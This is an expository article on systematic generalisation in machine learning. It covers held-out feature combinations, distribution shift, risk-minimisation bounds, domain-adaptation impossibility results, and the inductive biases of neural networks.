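# Zero-shot systematic generalisation in machine learning: predicting cases that the training data leave out

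## What systematic generalisation means when training data have gaps

Machine learning fits a model to examples instead of having a programmer write out its rules. Systematic generalisation is a model's ability to answer correctly on new combinations of features after learning each feature from other combinations. For example, a model that has learned from blue rectangles and green triangles should recognise a blue triangle. *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization* (Li, 2022) used this example and described the task as straightforward for humans but still challenging for deep learning at the time.

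Systematic generalisation matters because real-world data leave out some combinations. A hospital may have records of thousands of patients on each of two drugs but of no patient on both. A driving system may have been trained on snow and on darkness, but never on snow at night. Anyone who uses a model in such a case relies on a prediction that has not been checked against any example.

### Training, testing and the average error

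Developers normally split their examples into a training set and a test set. The model learns only from the training set, so its error rate on the test set estimates how often it will err on new cases.

The standard way to train is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training examples. In 1991 Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, set out the problem behind it with three components. A generator produces inputs $x$, each independently of the others, from a fixed but unknown probability distribution. A supervisor attaches an answer $y$ to each input, again by a fixed and unknown rule. A learning machine can compute any function $f$ from some given set. The aim is to find the function with the lowest risk,

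$$R(f)=\int L(y,f(x))\,dP(x,y),$$

where the loss $L(y,f(x))$ is the penalty for answering $f(x)$ when the supervisor's answer is $y$, and $P$ is the joint distribution of inputs and answers. Nobody can compute this integral without knowing $P$. ERM therefore replaces it with the average over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat{R}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(y_i,f(x_i)).$$

Vapnik's illustration used digits from a US postal database, with 9,709 training examples and 2,007 test examples. A five-layer neural network trained by ERM had an error of 5.1 per cent on the test digits, against about 2.5 per cent for people. The 5.1 per cent figure is useful to a post office if future envelopes resemble those in the database. Statisticians call this assumption "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d., meaning that training, test and later cases are all drawn independently from one distribution.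 *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that work on generalisation often takes this for granted for the training and test sets.

An ordinary test score thus estimates the average error under the training distribution, which is the probability of each case in the training data. A distribution shift is any difference between these probabilities and those that apply when the model is used.

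### A grid with empty cells

Suppose a model looks at a picture of one object and names its shape and its colour. Shape and colour are the factors, the features by which one describes a case. With three values for each there are nine kinds of picture, and the training distribution might give them these invented probabilities:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | 20% | 15% | 20% |
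| Triangle | 20% | 15% | 0 |
| Circle | 0 | 9.9% | 0.1% |

The support of a distribution is the set of cases with nonzero probability. Here it consists of seven cells. Blue triangles and red circles lie outside it, although the training data include plenty of triangles, some circles, and many red and blue things.

Coverage is a looser notion. It concerns how many of the cases a system will be used on also occur in its training or test data, and how often. If all nine kinds are equally common in use, the seven kinds inside the support make up 78 per cent of cases. Blue circles are one of those seven, but their coverage is very thin, since they make up 11 per cent of the cases in use and only one training picture in a thousand.

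A model that names everything correctly except blue triangles and red circles scores 100 per cent on a test set from the training distribution, but is right 78 per cent of the time in use. A second model that also fails on blue circles has an expected test score of 99.9 per cent, a difference few developers would notice, but is right 67 per cent of the time in use.

### Four kinds of gap

The blue circle is a rare case inside the support. More data from the same source will help, because 10,000 pictures contain ten blue circles on average. A sample of 500 pictures has a chance of $0.999^{500}$, or about 61 per cent, of containing none. So a case's absence from a data set does not prove that it lies outside the support. To establish that, one has to know how the data were produced.

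The blue triangle is a held-out combination, meaning that the training data include other blue shapes and triangles of other colours, but no blue triangles. More pictures from the same distribution would still include none, so the model's answer for a blue triangle must come from what it learned from other combinations. Systematic generalisation means getting held-out combinations right by recombining what the model learned from the others.

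Extrapolation means handling factor values outside the range seen in training, such as an object of 30 centimetres when the training objects measured between 2 and 10. An unordered factor such as colour has no range, so if no training object was yellow, yellow is simply a new value. Kirk and colleagues rank these problems by expected difficulty, from easiest to hardest: values between those seen on an ordered scale, new combinations of seen values, values outside the range seen on an ordered scale, and new values of an unordered factor. The ranking is a judgement about what standard methods can handle, and a particular task may well not follow it.

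The remaining gap is inputs longer than any seen in training. A model may have learned from commands of up to ten words and then receive one of twenty. A longer input contains more parts, so the model has to apply what it learned more times, or at greater depth. Linguists call the human version of this capacity productivity. Kirk and colleagues' survey groups length with other numbers outside their training range. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, separate length from recombination because, they argue, a sentence of unseen length must put at least one word in a grammatical position that is new for it. If so, a model that can only rearrange words among familiar positions would handle every new pairing and still fail on longer sentences. Benchmarks such as SCAN, a collection of artificial commands, test length and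 recombination separately.

### Where the idea comes from

The word "systematic" came into the field from a dispute about the human mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, the attempt to explain thought with networks of simple connected units, the forerunners of today's neural networks. They defended the older "Classical" view that thinking consists of operations on structured symbols.

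Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument starts from the observation that any English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. They contrast this with learning a language from an enormous phrase book, where a person can memorise any entry without the others. Such a learner could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

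Speakers who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John" because the two sentences are built from the same parts. "The girl" and "John" are both noun phrases, "loves" is a transitive verb, and anyone who has mastered the pattern of noun phrase, verb, noun phrase can understand both sentences. If each sentence were an unanalysed whole, understanding one would no more bring understanding of the other than understanding "rabbit" brings understanding of "tree". Fodor and Pylyshyn make the same argument about thoughts. People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so the mental representations of the two thoughts must consist of the same parts. On their account, connectionist models do not require representations to have such parts, so they conclude that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thoughts. They expected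 the same to be true of animals, and would bet that no creature able to learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle would be unable to learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square.

They added that understanding carries over from one sentence to another only to the extent that each word makes about the same contribution to both. Knowing "kicked" and "bucket" does little to help someone understand the idiom "the man kicked the bucket". Similarly, if the two drugs above interact, a model that correctly learned the effect of each and then combined those effects would generalise systematically but predict the wrong result.

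Connectionists answered Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge in more than one way. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, denied its premise and pointed to the many attempts to build structured representations into networks. Paul Smolensky accepted that systematicity follows almost automatically from using symbols but takes ingenuity to achieve in a network. In his scheme, one list of numbers represents a role, such as the one who loves, and another represents its filler, such as John. Their tensor product, which multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, binds the filler to the role, so that the network has an analogue of a sentence with parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn had allowed that networks could be the hardware on which a symbolic mind runs, which made it hard to say whether a connectionist model refuted them or merely implemented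 what they described. Niklasson and van Gelder, in *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), noted that quite a number of models had by then appeared as answers to the challenge, but that it was generally unclear whether they met it.

Part of the trouble is that Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 question was about explanation. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate this with a language of exactly four sentences, written in logical notation as aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A speaker could behave perfectly by using a list of the four, but the list would not explain why every speaker has all four and none has three. Vegner and colleagues draw a matching distinction between systematic behaviour, which benchmarks measure, and systematic representations, which Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed to infer.

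For someone who needs a prediction about a held-out case, the model's behaviour matters most. Its representations still matter because no test can try every combination. Evidence that the model handles "blue" by the same internal means in every cell would be a stronger reason to trust it in unchecked cells than a good score on the checked ones, because that score may come from a shortcut.

### Li's definition and the meaning of "zero-shot"

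A formal version of the idea appears in Li (2022), in *On a Built-in Conflict between Deep Learning and Systematic Generalization*. Let each label $y$ have $K$ factors, $y=(y_1,\dots,y_K)$, and let $Y_{\text{train}}$ be the set of labels in the training data. A test of systematic generalisation requires, for every test case $(x,y)$,

$$y\notin Y_{\text{train}},\quad\text{and for each } i \text{ there is some } y'\in Y_{\text{train}} \text{ with } y'_i=y_i.$$

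No test label occurs in training, but each of its factor values does. The label (triangle, blue) meets both conditions in the grid, while (triangle, yellow) fails the second. A function $f$ achieves systematic generalisation if $f(x)=y$ for every test case, but experiments, including Li's, report the share of test cases that a model gets right.

Li's experiments created such a gap on purpose. He merged pairs of inputs from two data sets of ten classes each, for instance a picture of a garment and a handwritten digit, and asked the model to name both classes. With the classes numbered from 0 to 9, a first input of class 3 appeared in training only with second inputs of classes 3 to 7, a first input of class 4 only with classes 4 to 8, and so on, wrapping round after 9. Training therefore included only fifty of the hundred combinations, but every class in each data set appeared equally often.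 If a model fails on the other fifty, the cause can't be that a class of garment or digit was missing from training.

The definition treats the factors as parts of the model's answer. Under a strict reading, a model that predicts only whether an object will float could never face a systematic test, however strange the object, because both possible labels would surely appear in training. Most researchers would still want to count a new pairing of factors such as density and shape as a systematic test. In this wider use, the held-out combination is part of the description of the case, whatever form the answer takes.

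Kirk and colleagues' survey has a framework for reinforcement learning that fits the wider use. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect reward in an environment. A "context" fixes one version of the environment, for example by setting the game level or the friction of a surface. The researcher chooses a set of contexts for training and a set for testing, and the program's score is its average reward in the test set. "Zero-shot" means that the program gets no training in the test contexts and no data from them beforehand, though it may still adjust to what it observes during a single attempt.

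Zero-shot testing in this sense need not involve held-out combinations. In Procgen, a suite of computer-generated arcade games, researchers usually train a program on 200 randomly drawn levels and test it on the full range of levels. Most of the test levels are new, but they come from the same distribution as the training levels. A sharper test requires the experimenter to control the factors directly. The survey gives an example in which, during training, either friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies over that range while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines values that the program has met only separately, which Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation. A test with friction at 0.2 would be extrapolation.

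The same pattern occurs in engineering. The makers of a parachute for landing on Mars might test its strength under load in one trial and its opening in thin, fast-moving air in another. The parachute then faces both conditions together for the first time during the landing.

### New under which description?

Whether a case counts as a held-out combination depends on the factors used to describe it. Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper gives an example in a footnote. Suppose a network represents the thought that John loves the girl by three unanalysed features: John-as-lover, loves, and girl-as-loved. The reverse thought needs John-as-loved and girl-as-lover. The two thoughts then share only "loves", because John-as-loved and John-as-lover are unrelated features. "The girl loves John" is a new combination of familiar parts when described by words and roles, but when described by the network's own features,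 it contains two values that are new to the network.

Hadley's 1994 taxonomy, which Vegner and colleagues apply to modern benchmarks, distinguishes weak from strong systematicity. Weak systematicity means handling familiar words in new combinations when each word has already appeared in the same grammatical position. A learner that has seen "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim" needs only weak systematicity to handle "Mary loves John". Strong systematicity means handling a word in a position where it has never appeared, in simple or embedded sentences. Both tests use new sentences made of familiar words, but success on the weak test is much less impressive. Vegner and colleagues conclude that judging recombination requires first stating what the parts are and in which contexts they appeared during training.

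The number of new cases in a test depends on how the cases are described. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network on 100,000 small puzzles, each with its own invented language, and tested it on 200 more whose grammars combined the rules in new ways. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, compared the two sets while disregarding which nonsense word stood for which colour or operation. They found that 179 of the 200 test puzzles used a combination of operations that had already occurred in training, leaving only 21 new ones. Both counts are correct. The network had to work out afresh what each word meant, so it did face something new in all 200 puzzles, but a good score is much weaker evidence that it can recombine rules than it would be if all 200 combinations of operations were new.

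At the other extreme, a description can be so detailed that every case is new. No two photographs match in every pixel, so at that level of detail a model has never seen any of its test pictures, even if it was trained on thousands of similar red rectangles. The concepts of support and held-out combinations are informative only at a level of description where cases recur.

### Why the convex hull is a poor test of novelty

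Geometry might offer a way to define interpolation and extrapolation without choosing factors. If each input is a point whose coordinates are its raw numbers, such as pixel brightnesses, the convex hull of the training points is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. On a line this is the interval from the lowest point to the highest, and on a plane it is the area inside a rubber band stretched round the points. A common definition counts predictions for inputs inside the hull as interpolation and predictions for inputs outside it as extrapolation, and many people expect models to do well inside and badly outside.

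Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that the definition is of little use for data with many coordinates. A new point lies outside the hull if it goes further than every training point in even one direction, and a space of many dimensions has a great many directions. They cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of $N$ others tends to 1 if $N$ exceeds $2^{d/2}/d$ and to 0 if $N$ stays below it. For $d=100$ that threshold is about 11 trillion points, and even a small photograph has thousands of coordinates. The problem remains even if the data follow a simple curve, because it depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the curve.

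Balestriero and colleagues found the same result with real images. On the standard image collections MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet, the share of test pictures inside the hull fell exponentially as they took more pixels into account. They also tested a trained network's internal representation, which has 512 coordinates. With ten coordinates picked at random, between 90 and 95 per cent of the test pictures lay inside the hull. With thirty, 14 per cent did for MNIST, 1 per cent for ImageNet and none for CIFAR. Networks score well on ordinary test pictures like these, so being outside the hull does not by itself mean that a network will do badly on a picture. An appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also notes that with data of high intrinsic dimension, generalising requires extrapolation beyond the hull even when training and test cases come from one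 distribution.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputed part of this. He compressed the activity of a network's last hidden layer into the few dimensions it occupies. In that smaller space, most test points lay inside the hull of the training points. He still concluded that lying inside the hull does not seem to be the relevant criterion.

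The hull is misleading even in two dimensions. In the friction-and-gravity example, the training contexts form two edges of a square, and their hull is the triangle between those edges. Kirk and colleagues describe combinatorial interpolation as lying within the hull, but one of their examples, friction 0.5 with gravity 0.9, falls just outside the triangle, while friction 0.8 with gravity 0.8 falls inside. Both pairs are missing from the training data because friction and gravity never varied together.

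## What minimising training error guarantees, and what it leaves open

If a model makes few mistakes on enough independent training examples, it will very probably make few mistakes on new cases from the same distribution. This guarantee applies to the average error over that distribution, and it weakens when the mix of cases changes. It does not cover cases that the training distribution never produces. Many models can fit the training data equally well but give different answers on those cases, so the answers depend on which model the training procedure produces.

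### The guarantee for the training distribution

Suppose a learning method chooses from $M$ functions. A function with a true error rate above $\varepsilon$ answers one random example correctly with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and $n$ independent examples correctly with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. No more than $M$ functions can be that bad, so the chance that any of them fits the whole training set is at most $Me^{-\varepsilon n}$. Call this chance $\eta$ and solve for $\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1-\eta$, every function that fits all $n$ examples has an error rate of at most

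$$\varepsilon=\frac{\ln M+\ln(1/\eta)}{n}.$$

$M$ can be huge, because the error bound depends on it only through its logarithm. A description of 1,000 bits can single out any of $2^{1000}$ functions. If one of these functions fits a million examples perfectly, its error rate is at most 0.07 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence.

For imperfect fits, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, quote a more general bound. Before seeing the data, one gives each function $h$ a weight $P(h)$, with the weights adding up to 1. Then, with probability at least $1-\eta$,

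$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h))+\ln(1/\eta)}{2n}}.$$

If functions with short descriptions get larger weights, a simple function has a tight guarantee even when the method chooses from infinitely many functions. A network with far more parameters than training examples can therefore have a useful guarantee, as long as the function it learned compresses well.

Both bounds limit the average error and leave open where the errors fall, which may be on all the blue circles in the grid.

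### A changed mix of familiar cases

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of case $x$ in training, $q(x)$ its probability in use, and $e(x)$ the model's error rate on that case. Suppose that no case is more than $B$ times as likely in use as in training, so that $q(x)\le B\,p(x)$ for every $x$. Then the error rate in use is

$$\sum_x q(x)e(x)\;\le\;\sum_x B\,p(x)e(x)\;=\;B\sum_x p(x)e(x),$$

which is $B$ times the error rate on the training distribution. With $B=20$, an error rate of 0.1 per cent can become at most 2 per cent.

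The bound can be exact. The blue circles make up 0.1 per cent of the training distribution. If they make up 2 per cent of cases in use, a model that gets every blue circle wrong and everything else right will have 0.1 per cent error in training and 2 per cent in use. A model whose mistakes fall on cases that are rarer in use than in training will have a lower error in use.

The derivation assumes that only the frequencies of cases change and the right answer to each case stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. When $B=20$, guaranteeing 2 per cent error in use requires guaranteeing 0.1 per cent error on cases drawn at the training frequencies. By the formula for perfect fits, that takes twenty times as many examples as guaranteeing 2 per cent there.

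A developer who knows both distributions can instead weight each training example by $q(x)/p(x)$, so that the weighted training error estimates the error in use. The estimate is noisy when $B$ is large, because a few examples then receive much of the total weight. In a sample of 10,000 pictures, about ten blue circles would represent 2 per cent of cases in use. Weighting cannot account for blue triangles, because $p(x)$ is zero for them and the sample contains none.

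### Cases outside the support

Now let a share $\delta$ of the cases in use lie outside the support. The error rate in use splits into two parts:

$$(1-\delta)\times(\text{error inside})+\delta\times(\text{error outside}).$$

If the model fits the training distribution perfectly, the first part is zero. The error outside the support can be anything from 0 to 1, so the total error can be anything from 0 to $\delta$. In the grid with all nine kinds equally common in use, $\delta$ is 22 per cent, so a model that fits the training distribution perfectly can have any accuracy from 78 to 100 per cent.

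A model can give any of nine answers for a blue triangle and any of nine for a red circle, so 81 functions agree on the seven kinds inside the support and have the same training error. One of them is right about both missing kinds, 16 are right about exactly one, and 64 are wrong about both.

Suppose an imperfect model has an error rate of $\varepsilon$ in training, and no case inside the training support is more than $B$ times as likely in use as in training. If cases outside the support occur in use with probability $\delta$, the error rate in use is at most $B\varepsilon+\delta$. More data from the same source can reduce $\varepsilon$ but not $\delta$.

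Published bounds have a similar form. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) restates a standard theorem that bounds the error in a new setting by the sum of four terms: the lowest error that any function in the class achieves on the training distribution, a term that shrinks with the number of examples, the average difference between the old and new labelling rules, and the distance between the two distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of cases. In the grid it is 34 per cent, more than $\delta$, because it also counts kinds, such as blue circles, that are rare in the training data but not absent.

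### When unlabelled cases from the new setting are available

Examples of the new setting without their answers are often cheap. A developer might have many photographs of snow at night that nobody has labelled. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked when a learner can succeed with labelled examples from the training distribution and unlabelled ones from the distribution in use. They examined three assumptions:

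- The labelling rule is the same in both settings (covariate shift).
- The two distributions of inputs are close, as measured by the sets of inputs on which functions in the chosen class can disagree.
- Some function in the class has low error in both settings.

The first assumption is not enough even when combined with one of the other two. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the class consists of thresholds, functions that output 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. The training examples are the odd-numbered points in an evenly spaced sequence across this range, all labelled 0, and the cases in use are the even-numbered points. When the spacing is fine, every interval contains nearly the same share of each group, so the two distributions are close in the required sense. No point belongs to both groups, so covariate shift holds however the even-numbered points are labelled.

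The labels of the cases left out of training could all be 0 or all be 1. The learner receives the same data either way, and each of its answers on those cases is wrong under exactly one of the two rules. Its two error rates therefore add up to 1, so at least one of them is at least one half. Randomising its answers does not help. For any given learner, the proof uses whichever rule makes the error rate at least one half with probability at least one half.

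The other combination also fails, and its failure shows the risk of reweighting. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 1 up to 0.7, label 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and label 1 above 0.9. The threshold with the lowest training error has its cut-off at 0.7 and is wrong only on inputs above 0.9. If every case in use comes from above 0.9 and has label 1, this threshold is always wrong, while a learner that puts all the weight on training examples from that range is always right. If the cases in use have label 0 instead, the threshold is always right and the reweighting learner is always wrong. Ben-David and colleagues make both versions consistent with covariate shift by alternating training points and points in use above 0.9. In each version, some threshold does well on both the training data and the cases in use, but the learner can't tell which version it faces.

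If the inputs in the two settings are close and a single function works in both, even plain ERM can succeed in the new setting. But nobody can confirm that such a function exists without some labelled examples from the new setting. The same difficulty affects a popular approach to adapting neural networks, which trains a network to represent the two settings alike while keeping its error low on the labelled one. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple counterexample showing that this does not guarantee success.

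These are worst-case results, and others have looked for more favourable conditions. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner showed that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of those examples can be unlabelled ones from the new distribution, and no more labelled examples are needed than usual. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) objected to pessimistic readings of a related hardness proof because the proof has no implications for problems that would be easy to learn without the shift. If the labelled data leave a case open and no further assumption connects it to them, neither result identifies the right answer.

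### What no-free-lunch theorems add

The best-known theorems about the limits of learning from data are the "no free lunch" theorems of the 1990s. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved that every learner has an accuracy of 50 per cent on unseen cases with two possible answers, averaged over all possible labelling rules. Likewise, in the grid, whatever a model answers for a blue triangle agrees with 9 of the 81 possible rules, so its average accuracy over all of them is one in nine. In a later version by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, every learner has a task on which it does badly while some other learner does perfectly.

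Beyond the $\delta$ bound, the theorems show that no method can fill gaps well for every possible true rule. They do not show that a given method will fill a given gap badly. The average of one in nine comes from counting a rule that calls blue triangles "red circles" as just as likely as the ordinary rule, which nobody believes.

Goldblum and colleagues made this objection precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of data. Fewer than one in 500 million strings of a given length can be shortened by 30 bits or more, so an average over all labelling rules is almost entirely an average over noise. Real data sets compress well, and neural networks seem to favour compressible patterns too. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into images, trained image-recognition networks on them, and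 still proved useful guarantees. They also found that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave higher probability to number sequences with simple rules, and that language models with random, untrained weights did too.

That is good evidence against the idea that every problem needs its own specially designed learner. It is weaker evidence about held-out combinations, because a simple rule may fit the training data and still differ from the true rule on those combinations. Goldblum and colleagues treat the no-free-lunch question as separate from a model's failures on cases outside its training distribution.

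Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, argue that many standard learning algorithms, including ERM, take two inputs, the data and a class of functions that expresses the user's assumptions, whereas some accounts treat a learning algorithm as a function of the data alone. An algorithm that takes both can be justified relative to the class, roughly in the sense that it does about as well as the class allows. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) applies this to ERM, arguing that the no-free-lunch theorem counts against ERM with any particular class, since there are always situations for which that class is bad, but does not undermine the relative justification of the general principle.

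Many of the functions a neural network can represent tie for the lowest training error, including all 81 in the grid if the network is flexible enough. The architecture, starting weights and optimiser determine which one training produces. Two networks can therefore both carry out ERM perfectly and still give different answers for a blue triangle. A claim that ERM fails on held-out combinations is thus a claim about the inductive bias of a particular way of training.

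### A preference for low degree

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, worked out such a bias in a setting simple enough for proofs. Each input is a list whose entries are $+1$ or $-1$. Any function of such a list can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of different entries, and the degree of a product is the number of entries in it.

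Let the target be $x_1x_2$, and let $x_2$ always be 1 in training. On every training case $x_1x_2$ equals $x_1$, so both functions fit perfectly, and so does every mixture

$$(1-\alpha)x_1+\alpha x_1x_2.$$

When $x_2=-1$, the correct answer is $-x_1$ and the mixture gives $(1-2\alpha)x_1$, so the squared error is $4(1-\alpha)^2$. A learner biased towards low-degree functions returns $x_1$ ($\alpha=0$) and has a squared error of 4 on every unseen case.

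The same learner would have been right everywhere if the target had been $x_1$. The training data would have been identical, and these are the squared errors on the unseen cases:

| | Target is $x_1$ | Target is $x_1x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Learner returns $x_1$ | 0 | 4 |
| Learner returns $x_1x_2$ | 4 | 0 |

In this example $x_2=-1$ is a new value. Abbe and colleagues also tested a held-out combination in the strict sense, with the same target but only the pair $(-1,-1)$ missing from training. The lowest-degree function that is correct on the other three pairs is $x_1+x_2-1$, but it gives $-3$ instead of 1 on the missing pair, a squared error of 16. This function adds separate contributions from the two inputs, which would be correct if the true rule were additive.

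Abbe and colleagues proved the preference for low degree in two kinds of model. The first is the random-features model, a network in which only the output weights are trained and the first layer keeps its random starting weights. The proof covers targets that depend on a few of many inputs, in the limit of a very wide network, and requires a suitable activation function, the non-linear step that each unit applies. The preference is weaker with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The second is the linear network, for which the proof covers only linear targets. Here, low degree means that the network fits a constant effect with a constant term instead of with the input that never varied. This proof assumes small starting weights, and it covers fully connected networks only if they have two layers.

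For other models the evidence is experimental. Abbe and colleagues trained Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, on three target functions with 15 inputs. They used a version in which each position can draw on every other. Averaged over ten runs, the learned functions were very close to the lowest-degree functions that fit the training data. Fully connected networks showed the same tendency more weakly and kept part of the high-degree term.

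The preference also has exceptions within Transformers. When each position could draw only on earlier ones and the model had no explicit information about position, the result for a product of two inputs, one of them frozen, depended on where those inputs stood. On average, $\alpha$ was 0.55 and 0.47 in two of the eight arrangements tested, and at most 0.15 in the others. By the formula above, those two values correspond to squared errors of about 0.8 and 1.1 instead of 4. In another test, with a product of four inputs and one frozen, a Transformer almost recovered the true function when there were no irrelevant inputs, but adding a few brought back the low-degree answer.

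The same bias may explain some failures on longer inputs. In one example, a model must learn the product of $k$ inputs, each 1 or $-1$, but trains only on lists with at most $r$ values of $-1$. The number of $-1$s stands in for length. A function of degree $r$ then fits all the training data. Abbe and colleagues proved that the lowest-degree fit has an average squared error above $\binom{k-1}{r}^2$ when $r$ is below $k$. For 15 inputs and at most six $-1$s, this exceeds nine million, although every correct answer is 1 or $-1$. Their experiment with a fully connected network agreed with the theorem in direction, since the network learned less of the full product when the training inputs were shorter.

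Developers can use knowledge of the task to change the bias. One of the three targets was a sum of products that stays the same under a cyclic shift of its inputs, but its lowest-degree fit lacks this symmetry. Abbe and colleagues added a penalty for any change in the output when the inputs are reordered. This reduced the Transformer's average squared error from 8.14 to 0.95, with no training examples from the missing region. The lowest-degree fit is off by 8 on one input in eight, so its average squared error is 8, close to the Transformer's error without the penalty.

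### Straight lines beyond the data

Networks show a different bias when they extrapolate. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied plain networks with ReLU activations. As an input moves away from the origin in a straight line, each unit in such a network eventually stays on or off, so the output becomes linear. For two-layer networks in an idealised limit of infinite width and very small training steps, Xu and colleagues proved that the slope comes within $\varepsilon$ of a constant at a distance of order $1/\varepsilon$. In their experiments with ordinary networks, a straight line accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the predictions just outside the training range.

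Suppose such a network has learned $y=x^2$ from values of $x$ between $-1$ and 1, and beyond $x=1$ it continues in a straight line with the curve's slope at that point, which is 2. At $x=3$ it predicts 5, but the correct answer is 9. If the target had been $y=2x$, the same behaviour would have given the correct answer of 6. Xu and colleagues found that networks with many different sizes and settings extrapolated linear targets well and failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root targets.

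Extrapolation requires training data that extend in every direction from the origin, even when the target is linear. When Xu and colleagues held one input constant during training, like the frozen $x_2$ above, the networks' errors on linear targets became much larger. Xu and colleagues connect this with spurious correlations, such as those in an image collection where camels appear only in deserts.

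Xu and colleagues also changed the bias to match the task. Networks with a tanh activation, an S-shaped curve, extrapolated tanh targets well if the training range was wide enough, but did badly on other targets. Two-layer networks with a quadratic activation extrapolated quadratic targets, but four-layer ones did not, because stacking quadratic steps produces higher powers. Matching the bias to the task also worked on harder problems, such as finding shortest paths in a graph. When they built the non-linear steps of the calculation into the architecture or the inputs, the model only had to learn linear steps, and it predicted well on graphs with new sizes and structures.

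### Shared functions and unseen labels

Li argued that networks that predict several factors at once can be expected to avoid predicting new combinations, because training tends to reuse internal functions. A network that has learned to separate pictures by colour will reuse that boundary for shape wherever the training data allow, instead of learning a second one. He turned this into the assumption that, of two functions that fit the data, training is more likely to produce the one that draws fewer distinctions between inputs.

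Suppose a function answers "blue triangle" for some input, although no training example has that label. If every such answer is replaced with a label from the training data, the new function fits that data just as well and draws fewer distinctions, so training selects it over the original. The same argument rules out every other label absent from the training data. The trained model therefore never predicts a new combination, and its accuracy on held-out combinations is zero.

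To test the idea, Li used the merged pairs of pictures described earlier, as well as pairs of news texts, and varied how many layers the two answers shared. At one extreme each answer had its own network, and at the other they shared every hidden layer. The percentage of held-out combinations with both answers right was as follows:

| Architecture | Separate networks | All hidden layers shared |
|---|---|---|
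| Fully connected | 41.6 | 9.2 |
| Convolutional | 41.6 | 21.3 |
| ResNet50 | 41.8 | 8.3 |
| Vision Transformer | 29.3 | 3.8 |
| LSTM (text) | 26.0 | 21.6 |
| Transformer (text) | 28.4 | 22.1 |

Sharing lowered the score in every case, though only slightly for the two text models. The shared networks still scored above zero, so the assumption does not hold strictly, and Li presents it as a tendency. Sharing does not fully explain the errors, because separate networks also got most held-out combinations wrong. One likely reason is that a network trained only to predict the digit still receives the garment as input, and each class of garment appears with only five of the ten digits in the training data.

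Li's argument concerns classification, where the model chooses from a list of labels. Abbe and colleagues trained networks with numerical outputs. Every training answer was $1$ or $-1$, but on the missing pair $(-1,-1)$ the Transformer's learned function gave a value near $-3$. A bias against new answers is therefore not a general property of neural networks.

### From "undetermined" to "will fail"

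A trained model may still get a blue triangle right even though the training data do not determine the answer. The training data also leave open the answers to cases that models handle well. In Vapnik's postal example, the training set did not logically determine the label of any test digit, but the network still got about 95 per cent of them right because its bias suited handwritten digits.

The guarantee for the test digits, which came from the training distribution, also rests on a bias. If the class contains every possible labelling of the inputs and weights them all equally, $\ln M$ is so large that the bound is useless. Inside the support, however, the developer can find out whether the bias suits the task, because a bad one causes errors on an ordinary test set. Outside the support a bad bias can stay hidden, as in the $x_1x_2$ example, where learners with suitable and unsuitable biases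 have the same perfect score.

Training the model several times from different random starts is a poor substitute for such a test. If the networks disagree about a held-out case, at least some of them must be wrong, but they may also agree because they share a bias. In one of the arrangements with a frozen input, Abbe and colleagues' ten Transformers were nearly unanimous but wrong on every unseen case, with an average $\alpha$ of 0.00 and a standard deviation of 0.02.

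Predicting whether a model will succeed or fail on cases the training data leave out therefore requires two further claims, one about which function training will pick and one about how the true rule behaves on those cases. Researchers can sometimes supply both in advance for small models. Xu and colleagues' theorem implies that a wide ReLU network will extrapolate a linear target correctly from suitably varied data but will fail to extrapolate a quadratic one, and their experiments matched both predictions.

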